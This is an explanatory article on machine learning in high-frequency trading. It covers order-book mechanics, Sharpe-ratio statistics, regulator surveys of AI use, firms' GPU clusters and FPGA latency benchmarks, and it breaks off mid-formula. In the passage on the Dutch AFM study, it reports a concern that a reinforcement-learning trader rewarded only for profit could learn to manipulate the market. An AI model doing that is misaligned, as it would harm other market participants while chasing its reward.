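# Machine learning and high-frequency trading: where it is used and whether it earns lasting returns

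## How electronic markets work and how a trading edge is measured

Hedge funds and proprietary trading firms use machine learning, which fits statistical models to past data, to forecast prices, set the prices at which they offer to buy and sell, and carry out large orders. They use it over horizons from millionths of a second to months. At the short end, it overlaps with high-frequency trading (HFT), which is automated trading with very fast reactions, many orders and short holding periods. Firms train the models mainly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. For the fastest reactions, they use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure for one task.

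High-frequency trading (HFT) has no agreed definition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (Federal Register, 2010), listed the traits usually associated with it: very fast programs, servers placed beside the exchange's own, positions that open and close quickly, many cancelled orders, and little held overnight. Estimates at the time typically put HFT at half or more of US share trading. It is harder to determine whether machine learning earns its users lasting profits, partly because firms keep most of their results private and partly because a small edge is hard to distinguish from luck.

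### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets run on an electronic limit order book, according to an estimate that *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) cites. The book is an exchange's live list of unfilled buy and sell orders, sorted by price and then by arrival time. A small one, for a share that costs about $20, might look like this:

| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
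|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 500 | $20.01 | 300 |
| $19.99 | 800 | $20.02 | 400 |
| $19.98 | 600 | $20.03 | 900 |

Suppose the highest price any buyer is offering for a share, the bid, is $20.00, and the lowest price any seller is asking, the ask, is $20.01. The gap between them is the spread, here one cent. The average of the bid and ask, $20.005, is the mid-price, which traders use as a rough measure of what the share is worth at that moment. Costs this small are easier to compare in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. One cent is 5 basis points of a $20 share but 50 of a $2 share.

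A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades at once with whatever is waiting. In this book, a market order to buy 500 shares takes all 300 at $20.01 and another 200 at $20.02, for an average of $20.014. The buyer pays 0.9 cents a share, or 4.5 basis points, above the original mid-price. The order also raises the best ask to $20.02 and the mid-price to $20.01.

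*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives a similar example from a real snapshot of the Microsoft order book, in which the bid was $24.062 and the ask $24.069. An order arrives to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. It buys the 1,700 shares available within that limit, the other 300 become the new best bid at $24.08, and the ask rises to $24.09. This one order raises the mid-price by about 8 basis points, nearly three times the original spread.

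A trader who posts an order and waits gets a better price than one who trades immediately, but may never trade. Most exchanges fill the oldest order first when several have the same price, so arriving early helps even a trader with no forecast.

### Earning the spread, and losing it

Market making is quoting prices to buy and sell at the same time to earn the spread. A firm at the front of both queues in the book above might buy 100 shares at $20.00, sell 100 at $20.01 and keep a dollar. Many exchanges also pay a small rebate for orders that wait in the book. Market makers have to revise their quotes constantly. The SEC's Federal Register release described cancellation rates of 90% or more and orders that often lasted a second or less.

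The danger is adverse selection, the loss a quoting trader suffers when better-informed or faster traders trade against its orders. Suppose the firm's buy order fills at $20.00 just before the mid-price falls by two cents. The firm bought half a cent below the old mid-price, but its purchase price is 1.5 cents above the new one. If the mid-price doesn't move after the firm's other fills, the firm breaks even when one fill in four is bad and loses money when more are. This is why, as the SEC observed, professional firms like to trade with individual investors, who on average know less about where the price will go in the next few moments. Much of a market maker's forecasting is therefore meant to avoid bad fills. A model that predicts them slightly better than chance can be worth more than one that finds profitable trades, provided the firm can cancel its orders in time. Some of the traders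 on the other side know only that the quote is out of date, and profit by trading before the firm can update it (latency arbitrage).

Arbitrage exploits a gap between two prices that should agree. An exchange-traded fund, for example, is a share in a basket of other shares. When the fund costs less than its basket, an arbitrageur buys the fund and sells the basket. The two positions largely cancel each other's risk, so the arbitrageur can hold them for days if the gap is slow to close. The arbitrageur usually trades at prices a market maker has posted, and both can profit, the arbitrageur from the gap and the market maker from the spread.

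Under the rules in force in 2010, US exchanges could charge traders up to 0.3 cents a share for taking posted prices. With the quotes unchanged, buying the $20 share at the ask and later selling it at the bid could therefore cost 1.6 cents, or 8 basis points, before any gain from the forecast.

### Who trades, and for how long

A proprietary trading firm trades its own capital. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated fund that invests outside clients' money for a fee. Levine (2025), in *High-Speed Traders Slow Down*, adds that hedge funds tend to buy what they think will go up, while proprietary firms are more often market makers. The distinction is rough, as he notes, because some hedge funds trade at high frequency and some proprietary firms hold positions for a long time.

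Holding periods distinguish trading strategies better than legal form does. A trade on a stale price can be over in microseconds, and the firm with the shortest latency (the delay between a market event and the trader's response) usually wins. When positions are held for minutes, forecasting where orders are pushing the price starts to matter more than saving another microsecond. A fund that holds shares for months may rank thousands of companies by their accounts and past returns, and it gains almost nothing from a faster connection.

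It gains capacity instead, which is the amount of money a strategy can trade before its own orders remove the profit. In the small book described earlier, a trader who knows that the bid is about to rise to $20.02 can earn a cent on each of the 300 shares on sale at $20.01. The next 400, at $20.02, will earn nothing, and any bought after that will lose money. A perfect forecast is worth $3 here, or $1.20 if the trader pays the 0.3-cent fee in both directions. A fast firm has to find thousands of such chances a day. A large fund could not invest a billion dollars this way, so it has to look for slower price moves that are big enough to stay profitable after its own buying raises the price. Institutions that reveal a large order too early see prices move against them, a problem that the SEC release treated as a permanent feature of trading in size.

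### Two ways for a machine to learn

Most machine learning in this field is either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Supervised learning fits a model to past examples to predict a known target. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) uses the difference in size between the queues at the best bid and the best ask to predict the direction of the next price move. If buyers want 500 shares at $20.00 and only 300 are for sale at $20.01, the natural guess is that the price will rise. A neural network makes the same kind of prediction with far more inputs and a more flexible formula. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that raise a reward. For example, the program might learn how to sell 100,000 shares over an hour, with the average selling price as its reward. Trial and error with real orders costs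 money, and recorded data cannot show how other traders would have responded to orders that nobody sent, so researchers train such programs largely in simulated markets.

### From a forecast to a Sharpe ratio

An edge here means an expected profit per trade, after costs, that comes from something competitors lack. Investors use several measures to judge whether a trader has one. Alpha is return beyond what exposure to known market risks explains. A fund that holds the market and gains 10% when the market gains 10% has an alpha of zero. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, usually per year. The information ratio divides the average return above a benchmark by the volatility of that excess return. For a trader whose benchmark is cash, the two ratios are the same.

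Both ratios depend on how good the forecasts are and on how many of them there are. The information coefficient is the correlation of forecasts with outcomes, zero for guesswork and one for perfect foresight. Breadth is the number of independent bets, which the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, counts per year. Richard Grinold put the two together in 1989 in an approximation that Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, takes as his starting point:

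information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

Even-money bets illustrate the formula. A trader who wins 51% of the time, gaining 1 on each win and losing 1 on each loss, makes an average of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per bet, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. If the trader bets on rises and falls equally often, the information coefficient is also 0.02. Over n independent bets, the expected profit grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation of the total profit grows only with √n, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.02 × √n.

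| Independent bets a year | Sharpe ratio without costs | With a cost of 0.01 per bet | With a cost of 0.02 per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The same slight skill makes 51% of days profitable at one bet per trading day and, before costs, about 90% of days profitable at 4,000 bets. This is the basic attraction of trading often. As the last column shows, a cost of 0.02 per bet, a fiftieth of the stake, cancels the expected profit at every frequency, so making more bets does not help.

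A model can predict prices well above chance and still have no edge if price moves are too small to cover the spread. Each trade gains or loses the size of the price move, so a forecast that is right 51% of the time earns, on average, about 2% of the typical move. To cover a 5-basis-point spread, it needs moves of 250 basis points, or 2.5%. Shares of large companies seldom move that far in a day, let alone in a second. A short-horizon forecaster therefore has to be much more accurate than 51%, trade shares with a far narrower spread, or use limit orders and collect the spread instead of paying it.

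Breadth is also easy to overcount. Forty bets on forty bank shares on the same morning may be closer to one bet on banks. Suppose the 10,000 bets are made 40 a day, and the results of any two bets on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The 40 bets are then equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the Sharpe ratio drops from 2 to 0.9. The drop is larger at a million bets a year, where 4,000 correlated bets a day are equivalent to about ten independent ones and the ratio falls from 20 to 1.

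Menchero warns against this mistake. Breadth equals the number of assets only when their residual returns, the part the benchmark does not explain, are uncorrelated. He writes that many practitioners use the number of stocks anyway and get overly optimistic information ratios. He also describes a 2015 result by Ding and Martin. If the information coefficient varies over time, the information ratio levels off as the number of assets grows, approaching the average coefficient divided by its standard deviation. Constraints lower the ratio further. For example, a fund that is not allowed to bet on falling prices cannot make full use of half its forecasts. The transfer coefficient, a multiplier below one, accounts for this loss.

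*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) suggests that true annualized Sharpe ratios are unlikely to be much above 2.5 for strategies measured on daily returns. A very fast strategy with little capacity can have a true ratio several times higher. For other strategies, a figure that high more likely reflects a cost left out of the calculation, or bets that were less independent than they looked.

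### How long luck takes to rule out

The Sharpe ratio is, apart from scaling, the t-statistic that statisticians use to judge whether an average differs from zero. For a yearly Sharpe ratio,

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence of skill, because a trader with no skill would reach it only a little over 2% of the time. Reaching it takes 16 years at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, four years at 1, and three months at 4. The trader with the 51% bet needs 10,000 bets, which take 40 years at 250 bets a year and one year at 10,000.

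These times are somewhat optimistic. They show when a skilled trader's *expected* t reaches 2, but about half of such traders would still have a t below 2 at that point. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about eight years to have an 80% chance of passing.

The shape of the returns matters as well. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses a measure that Bailey and López de Prado proposed, the minimum track record length, which is the shortest record for which an observed Sharpe ratio differs statistically from zero. Their formula, with the Sharpe ratio S per period and z for the required confidence, is

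minimum length = 1 + [1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²] × (z/S)²

Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme results of either kind are common. With monthly data, a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 takes a little over four years to reach z = 2 if returns are bell-shaped, but about seven years if they have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10. Market making can have this profile, with many small gains and an occasional bad day, so a short record without a bad day will overstate its performance.

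Another error comes from turning a monthly Sharpe ratio into a yearly one. Analysts often multiply it by √12, which *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed is not valid in general. It fails, for instance, when good months tend to follow good months, because a year is then riskier than twelve unrelated months would be. Practice has not caught up with these old warnings. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) calls inference from the ratio "routinely flawed", and the first fault it lists is reporting the ratio without a significance test. The test should be stricter still when a researcher has tried many strategies and shows only the best.

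Slow strategies are hard to judge because an edge with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 could easily disappear during the sixteen years it takes to show that it exists. Firms can confirm the edge of a fast strategy within months, but outsiders mostly can't because the firms own the trading records.

### Why an edge should fade, and why some reward should remain

Suppose a second trader learns that the bid in the small book is about to rise to $20.02. Only one of them can buy the 300 shares at $20.01. If the sellers learn it too, they raise their price and neither trader earns the cent. The forecast is just as accurate, but the price now reflects it. Competition erodes every edge in this way, and does so faster when the signal is easy to find and copy.

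In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* why this argument cannot be extended to the conclusion that no forecast should make money. If prices already reflected all information, people who paid to gather it would get nothing back, so they would stop paying. But once everyone had stopped, the first person to start again would profit.

Their model has one safe asset and one risky one. The return on the risky asset has two parts, one that any trader can observe by paying a cost c and one that nobody can observe. Traders who pay are informed; the others see only the price. The price does not give everything away, because it also moves with random changes in supply, and the uninformed cannot tell those from the purchases of the informed. As more traders pay for the information, their advantage shrinks for two reasons: the price reveals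 more of what they know, and there are fewer uninformed traders to gain from. Traders keep switching until both groups are equally well off. At that point

√(V_price / V_info) = e^(ac)

where V_price is the uncertainty (variance) about the return that remains for somebody who sees only the price, V_info is what remains for somebody who has bought the information, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If c is above zero, the right side is above one, so the price always leaves something out. If c falls, the gap narrows.

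Grossman and Stiglitz could prove this only for a particular case, with bell-shaped returns and one form of risk aversion, though the intuition does not seem to depend on it. The surviving reward is modest, because the informed earn more than the uninformed before costs but are no better off after paying c. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect trading revenue to last, but not profit above cost among firms that can all buy the same data, chips and staff at the same price. To keep earning that profit, a firm needs something the others cannot get on equal terms. Cheaper machine learning could even hurt its users as a group, since a lower c in the model means more informed traders and prices that already reflect more of the information they would trade on.

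A claim that machine learning earns lasting returns therefore has to pass three tests. First, a profit must remain after costs, which include the spread, fees, the trader's own effect on the price and, for a firm as a whole, staff and computers. An accurate forecast does not guarantee this, as the 51% bet showed. Second, the profit must continue beyond the period in which somebody discovered it, for long enough that luck is a poor explanation, and after competitors have had time to respond. Third, machine learning must have caused the profit. A firm with the fastest connection may earn the same money with a simple rule, a turbulent year can raise every market maker's profits, and a company that trades with models may owe its best results to an unrelated investment. The cleanest evidence would come from comparing the same firm's results with and without the model, while keeping its speed and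 capital the same.

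## What firms and regulators say about machine learning in trading

Trading firms seldom publish that kind of comparison. Most of what they and their regulators have made public is about who uses machine learning and for what. The most detailed account comes from the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which supervises a relatively large group of proprietary trading firms in Amsterdam.

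### Inside the algorithms of four Dutch firms

In 2022 the AFM gave questionnaires to several firms that trade at high frequency, mainly as market makers or arbitrageurs, and then discussed the answers with the firms' specialists. It published the results in March 2023 in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. There were four firms, according to the accompanying announcement, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms that traded shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

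The AFM explains that a firm might say it does not use machine learning in its trading, yet say yes when asked whether its algorithms take a price or volatility estimate from a machine-learning model. This machine-learning component is a separate program from the trading algorithm and need not send any orders.

The AFM distinguishes implicit from explicit use of machine learning. In implicit use, a model makes a forecast, but a programmer still decides what follows from it. For example, an algorithm might send a buy order whenever it predicts that the price will be higher one second from now. Experienced traders could write the forecasting rule, such as that a share which has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising. Or the firm could replace that rule with a model fitted to past data and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In explicit use, the model determines the action.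 The AFM's example is a reinforcement-learning program for a market maker that can place a buy order at any of 100 price levels and has learned which level was most profitable in similar conditions.

Almost everything the AFM found was implicit use with supervised learning. The models ranged from linear and logistic regression to neural networks. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

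chance of a rise = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a feature, a number that describes the market, and training sets the constant b and the weights w to fit past examples. One common feature is the imbalance between the queues at the best bid and ask, which in the small order book from the previous section is (500 − 300) / (500 + 300) = 0.25. If this were the only feature, with a weight of 2 and a constant of zero, the estimated chance of a rise would be 62%. A hard-coded rule might cancel the firm's sell order at $20.01 whenever this estimate exceeds 60%. Such a rule protects a market maker from adverse selection. The AFM reports that the firms changed and canceled orders in response to continuously updated forecasts.

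The models firms used had hundreds or thousands of features. Most came from a few properties of the order book: the quantity on offer, the recent price trend, volatility and imbalance. Firms measured each property over many time windows, such as the last 1, 10 and 20 microseconds, and combined the results. For example, four properties over twelve windows give 48 features, and multiplying those in pairs adds 1,128 more. Recent data predicted prices better than older data, and the firms regularly updated their models' weights. None of the models used fundamental analysis, such as a company's earnings.

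A thousand features are therefore different descriptions of one order book rather than separate sources of information. Competitors can see the same order book, and the AFM noted that many firms used a similar subset of features. If these models give a firm an edge, it has to come from better weights, better data handling or faster action, and rivals can work on all of these.

Relying on the order book also leaves a model open to spoofing, in which a trader places orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others about demand. If a spoofer adds 1,000 shares to the bid in the example, the imbalance rises to 0.67 and the model's estimate rises from 62% to 79%. The AFM warned that when an algorithm uses hundreds of interacting features, a firm may take longer to notice that somebody is misleading it. Most of the firms were not very concerned about being able to explain a model's forecasts.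 They thought regulators should judge an algorithm by the orders it sends. The AFM replied, reasonably, that someone has to be able to explain an algorithm's behaviour after it seems to have disrupted a market.

In options trading, the firms used machine learning less to decide order prices and more to set inputs such as volatility. They used unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without a known target, mainly in research, for example to group shares that behave alike. None of them used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it might become promising. The firms and the AFM saw a substantial risk that a program trained this way, if rewarded only for profit, would learn to manipulate the market.

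The AFM's figure is a share of algorithms, not weighted by trading volume or profit. A firm would score 80% if four of its five algorithms took a volatility estimate from a simple regression. The AFM says that its findings are not representative of HFT in general. It looked only at algorithms that make their own trading decisions and left out those that carry out orders somebody else has decided on. Reinforcement learning is a natural fit for the excluded group, so its absence from the sample does not mean that nobody was using it.

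The study gives no profit figures. Even if all four firms were very profitable, that would not show that machine learning was the reason, since there was no comparable firm without it. If nearly every algorithm at every major competitor uses machine learning, it may be necessary for staying in business without giving any firm an advantage over the others.

### Why the surveys disagree

Later surveys cover many more firms and report much lower figures for trading. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports on an AFM questionnaire that 323 institutions answered in the first half of 2025. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) describes a survey by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence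 in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the survey's main results.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM, carried out in 2022 | Four major proprietary trading firms | An algorithm with any machine-learning component | 80–100% of share and futures algorithms |
| AFM, carried out in 2025 | 323 institutions, including 36 proprietary traders | Any use of AI, now or planned within 12 months | 53% of all institutions, 72% of proprietary traders |
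| ESMA, carried out in 2025 | 728 firms | Individual AI applications, in use or in development | 13 of 836 were for algorithmic trading or HFT |
| Bank of England and FCA, as reported by DIGIT | 196 firms | Any current use of AI | 86% of firms |
| The same survey, detailed questions | 105 of those firms | AI agents that execute trades, in use or planned within a year | At most 9% of firms |

These results are consistent with one another because each uses a different denominator. ESMA's 13 applications are only 1.6% of its total, but ESMA counted projects, so a market maker's entire forecasting system could count the same as a small bank's translation tool. Its sample also missed most of the firms relevant here. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses, while the Netherlands supplied only eight responses. A third of the firms had ten employees or fewer.

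The AFM's 2025 survey is more useful, since it reports separately on proprietary traders. Of the 36 that took part, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. Among those 26, 73% used it to gather information, 65% to tune the parameters of trading algorithms, and 62% to forecast prices. The firms forecasting prices numbered 16, or 44% of all 36. That is far below the earlier study's 80% to 100%, but the survey gives a share of firms of every size, while the earlier study looked inside four large ones. Some of the ten firms that answered no may also have been running regressions that they did not think of as AI, a misunderstanding the AFM had described two years earlier.

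Reinforcement learning does appear in the newer survey. Of the about 45 institutions that used machine learning, 13 reported reinforcement learning and 36 reported supervised learning. The count of 13 covers every type of licence, including fund managers, and does not show what the institutions used reinforcement learning for, so it is not enough to conclude that trading firms took it up between 2022 and 2025.

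For most respondents, "AI" mainly meant software that processes language. The AFM found that, among institutions that used AI or planned to, 94% relied on general-purpose models and only 18% on models they had developed themselves. Of all 323 respondents, 71% had no AI budget for 2024. ESMA found that the main uses across the EU included drafting, summarising, data processing and writing code. Firms rated expected cost savings a stronger reason to invest than higher revenue (2.1 against 1.2 on a five-point scale). A rise in these adoption rates would therefore be weak evidence of a change in trading.

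The British definition is broader still. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous edition of the survey, defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. Firms reported some linear models as AI, but gradient boosting models were by far the most common type, at 32% of all applications. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Banks dominated the sample of 118 firms, and the survey had no separate category for proprietary traders. The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators caution that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit the comparison.

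The 9% figure concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to DIGIT, about 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relayed a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. That report presumably also refers to agents. Nobody approves each order that an algorithm sends within microseconds, and at the four Dutch firms a machine-learning forecast commonly triggered such orders. A company can truthfully say that people make its trading decisions if it means that people wrote the rules.

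International bodies have reported similar findings in less detail. In a 2025 report, IOSCO, the association of the world's securities regulators, listed algorithmic trading among the common uses of AI, alongside automated investment advice, research and market sentiment analysis. The AMF, the French financial regulator, worked with ESMA on *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026), which found steady growth in AI use, but its 100 respondents included listed companies and law and audit firms as well as financial firms.

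Investment funds look more cautious than fast traders. Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds* describes a review in which ESMA concluded that few EU funds had deeply overhauled their strategies because of AI. ESMA relied on the funds' own assessments and disclosure documents, so it could have missed a fund that changed its methods quietly or accepted an exaggerated claim.

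### From pairs trading to deep learning

Funds were trading on statistical patterns long before they advertised AI. In the mid-1980s a group at the investment bank Morgan Stanley looked for pairs of shares whose prices usually moved together. When the two prices drifted apart, the group bought the share that had become relatively cheap and sold the other. In 1988 Renaissance Technologies started its Medallion fund, and D. E. Shaw, another computer-driven hedge fund, opened. In 1991 a group of physicists founded the Prediction Company in Santa Fe to forecast markets with methods from chaos theory.

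Part of the change since then is in vocabulary. A trader who fitted a linear regression to past prices in 1985 would have called it statistics, but the same regression would now count towards the AFM's 80% to 100%. Two Sigma, a hedge fund founded in 2001, describes its approach as scientific and lists machine learning among its main tools. Voleon, founded in 2007, presents itself as having been a machine-learning firm from the start. Man AHL, a computer-driven division of the British fund manager Man Group, says it began using machine-learning models with client money in about 2014, after several years of research.

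Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came later. Interest in it spread after 2012, when a network trained on two GPUs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer says that it first took live stock positions using a deep-learning model in October 2016, and that AI models drove almost all its strategies by the end of 2017.

Most of the industry adopted complex models more slowly. In a presentation for ESMA, Bagattini (2024) described simple models such as regressions and decision trees as widespread in securities markets, but neural networks and reinforcement learning as still rare. The AFM had found neural networks at some of the four firms it studied two years earlier. High-frequency firms have a reason to be ahead, since the order book gives them far more examples to learn from than a fund gets from monthly returns.

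### What firms disclose about their models and computers

Proprietary trading firms disclose little about their forecasts but more about their computers. Hudson River Trading, a New York firm, describes its use of deep learning and its work on what it calls "foundation models for markets". A foundation model is a large neural network that learns general patterns from broad data, which engineers then adapt to many tasks. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and a market model could learn similarly from the sequence of orders, cancellations and trades in thousands of shares and futures. The firm could then adapt the model to a share with little trading history.

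If that worked, machine learning could give a firm an edge that is hard to copy, because few competitors could afford the data and computing. But the phrase isn't evidence that it works. A firm could train such a model and find that its forecasts are no better than a smaller model's, or are better but arrive too late to trade on.

Jane Street, another New York firm, has a site in Texas with 4,032 GPUs. Both firms signed contracts in 2026 with CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU computing. XTX Markets, a London market maker, says its research cluster has more than 25,000 GPUs, and announced in January 2025 that it would spend over €1 billion on data centres in Finland. The firms use these machines mainly for research and training. Measuring how fast a GPU can respond to a market event requires hardware tests. In the AFM's 2025 survey, most Dutch institutions that used AI, or planned to,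 ran it only on commercial cloud services, but proprietary traders made up most of the 34 that combined the cloud with private machines.

The size of a firm's GPU cluster is a poor guide to how much machine learning it uses in trading. High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs but used some of it for the language models of DeepSeek, the AI company it founded in 2023. Jane Street has been both a customer of CoreWeave and an investor in it. Firms also use GPUs to run backtests and price options, neither of which requires a machine-learning model.

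Trading firms describe their computing clusters more readily than their forecasts. A large cluster impresses the engineers a firm wants to hire, and describing it gives competitors little they can use. A working forecast loses value once others know it, so a firm that had one would not disclose its details. Recruitment pages are advertising, and a firm without a working forecast could publish the same page. They are therefore better evidence of the skills a firm is looking for than of what its models achieve.

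### False claims and costly signals

Some claims about AI have been false. In March 2024 the SEC settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said for several years that it used machine learning on its clients' data to help choose investments, but according to the SEC it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and advertised AI-driven forecasts, claims the SEC also found misleading. The firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

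Both companies sold advice to the public, and neither was a high-frequency trader. Selling to the public gave them a motive to overstate their use of AI that a firm trading only its own money lacks. The cases are more relevant to hedge funds, which also have to attract clients. The AFM treats such "AI-washing" as a current risk. Its factsheet *AI in Capital Markets* defines the term as overstating or misrepresenting a firm's use of AI, and the full report of the same name (2026) lists it among the risks that arise before a trade.

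A firm's spending on machine learning is more convincing than a slogan about it. A firm that trades its own capital has no clients to impress and would hardly buy thousands of GPUs unless it expected to recover the cost. That expectation could be wrong, and the increase in revenue needed to recover the cost may be quite small. Suppose 4,032 GPUs cost $50,000 each, including the servers around them, and last four years. They would cost about $200 million in total, or $50 million a year, before electricity and staff. A firm with trading revenue of $10 billion a year would recover this if its models raised revenue by 0.5%. Revenue can vary by far more than that from year to year as markets become busier or quieter, so an outsider could not detect the improvement in the firm's accounts.

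The firm itself might be able to measure the gain by running the old and new models side by side. Part of that gain could still be defensive, because each large market maker may need the new computers just to avoid losing trades to the others.

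## Speed tests of trading hardware: FPGAs, GPUs and the size of models

A fast trade may leave only microseconds for inference, the step in which a trained model makes a prediction, though training the model can take days on thousands of GPUs. If a competitor's order arrives first, even an accurate forecast may earn nothing. Firms therefore have to choose the model and hardware together, and hardware makers publish speed tests to win their business.

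### From a market message to an order

Suppose somebody buys the last shares on sale at $20.01. The exchange sends out a message about the trade, and each firm's response goes through roughly the same steps:

1. The message travels from the exchange to the firm's computer.
2. A network card turns the signal into bits.
3. A decoder picks out the share, the price and the quantity.
4. The system updates its copy of the limit order book.
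5. It recalculates the features and runs the forecasting model.
6. A trading rule decides whether to send or cancel an order, and a risk check compares any new order with limits on price, size and total position.
7. The system encodes the order and sends it to the exchange.

Over long distances, most of the delay is the time the signal takes to travel. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond through air but only about 200 through glass fibre. Over 1,000 kilometres, a microwave link takes about 3.3 milliseconds and a fibre cable about 4.9. Microwave links carry less data and bad weather can interrupt them, so firms use them for a few important prices rather than whole order books. Firms that want to react to events on an exchange rent space for their servers in its data centre (co-location), where exchanges commonly give every tenant a cable of the same length.

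An ordinary server loses time between the other steps. The network card copies the message into memory, the operating system passes it to the trading program, and the program may have to wait for data that is not in the processor's fast cache. These delays vary from one message to the next. Firms avoid some of them by letting the program read the network card directly and reserving a processor core for the program.

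An FPGA avoids most of them. The bits go from the network port through a chain of circuits that each do one job, such as decoding a price. No operating system or other program competes for the circuits, so similar messages take almost the same number of clock cycles. A custom chip has such circuits permanently built in, which can make it even faster, but changing the design requires making a new chip. A few top firms use custom chips and others use FPGAs, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

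| Hardware | Published speed | Work needed to change the design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor (CPU) | 479 microseconds for a model with 7,203 parameters, on a laptop | Edit and recompile a program, often in minutes |
| GPU | 4.7 microseconds for about 160,000 parameters | Edit a program, with specialist tuning for the best speed |
| FPGA | Under 2 microseconds for the same model, 14 nanoseconds with no model | Compile a new circuit, which can take hours, and test it |
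| Custom chip | Trading firms keep their figures private | Design and manufacture a new chip, at a cost of months and often millions of dollars |

The laptop figure comes from software that nobody had tuned for trading, so it overstates how slow a CPU has to be.

### Reaction times without a model

The fastest published results involve no forecasting. AMD, which makes FPGAs, asked STAC (2024), a company that audits trading technology, to test an AMD card with networking circuits from Exegy. The test, STAC-T0, measures the time from the last incoming bit needed for a decision to the first bit of the outgoing order. The minimum was 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light travels less than three metres through fibre in that time.

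A more realistic test, STAC-T1, plays back recorded data for E-mini futures (contracts on US share indices) and sends orders to a simulated exchange. Gidding (2024), in *STAC Update*, reported an average of 115 nanoseconds for an FPGA system from ADHOC, measured from the start of the market message to the start of the order. The average barely changed at eight times the data rate. The figure covers decoding, trading logic and encoding, but STAC (2024) describes the trading logic as minimal.

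Reaction times measured on a live exchange are much longer because they include time in the exchange's own network. Digital-AI-Finance's *Latency & Performance* quotes figures that Deutsche Börse published in March 2025 for T7, the system behind its derivatives exchange Eurex. The fastest reaction took 2,787 nanoseconds, measured from the point where T7 records outgoing market data to the point where it records incoming orders. In the most active products, about ten participants had reaction times below 2,830 nanoseconds, within 43 nanoseconds of the fastest. Given the STAC results, most of the 2,787 nanoseconds is probably time in cables and switches that every participant has to use.

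The fastest traders now compete over single nanoseconds. According to the research firm Celent, a Mosaic Finance white paper used Deutsche Börse's data to argue that the fastest participants had cut their reaction time from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years. These figures apparently exclude time spent in the shared network. Some reaction times were negative, meaning that the order appeared to start before the message that prompted it.

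Such figures could come from FPGAs that start sending an order before the full market message has arrived, a technique that Vincent Akkermans, a former developer at the trading firm Optiver, describes in Global Trading's *The need for speed*. If the firm turns out not to want the order, the FPGA leaves it incomplete and the exchange never processes it. At 10 gigabits per second, a 507-byte message like the longer ones in AMD's test takes 406 nanoseconds to arrive, so starting early can save more time than using a faster circuit.

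A neural network cannot run in the two nanoseconds of such a reaction. In a 2022 audit of neural-network speed, a single clock cycle took 3.6 nanoseconds on the FPGA that the British company myrtle.ai used.

### Neural networks in a few microseconds

STAC has a separate benchmark for inference, STAC-ML. It uses three sizes of long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. *Low Latency Financial LSTM Inference for STAC-ML Markets (Inference) Benchmark*, by Fowler, Chalmers and colleagues, lists the model sizes as 640 kilobytes, 4 megabytes and 120 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 160,000, 1 million and 30 million parameters.

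The main calculation in each layer of an LSTM is

z_t = W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b

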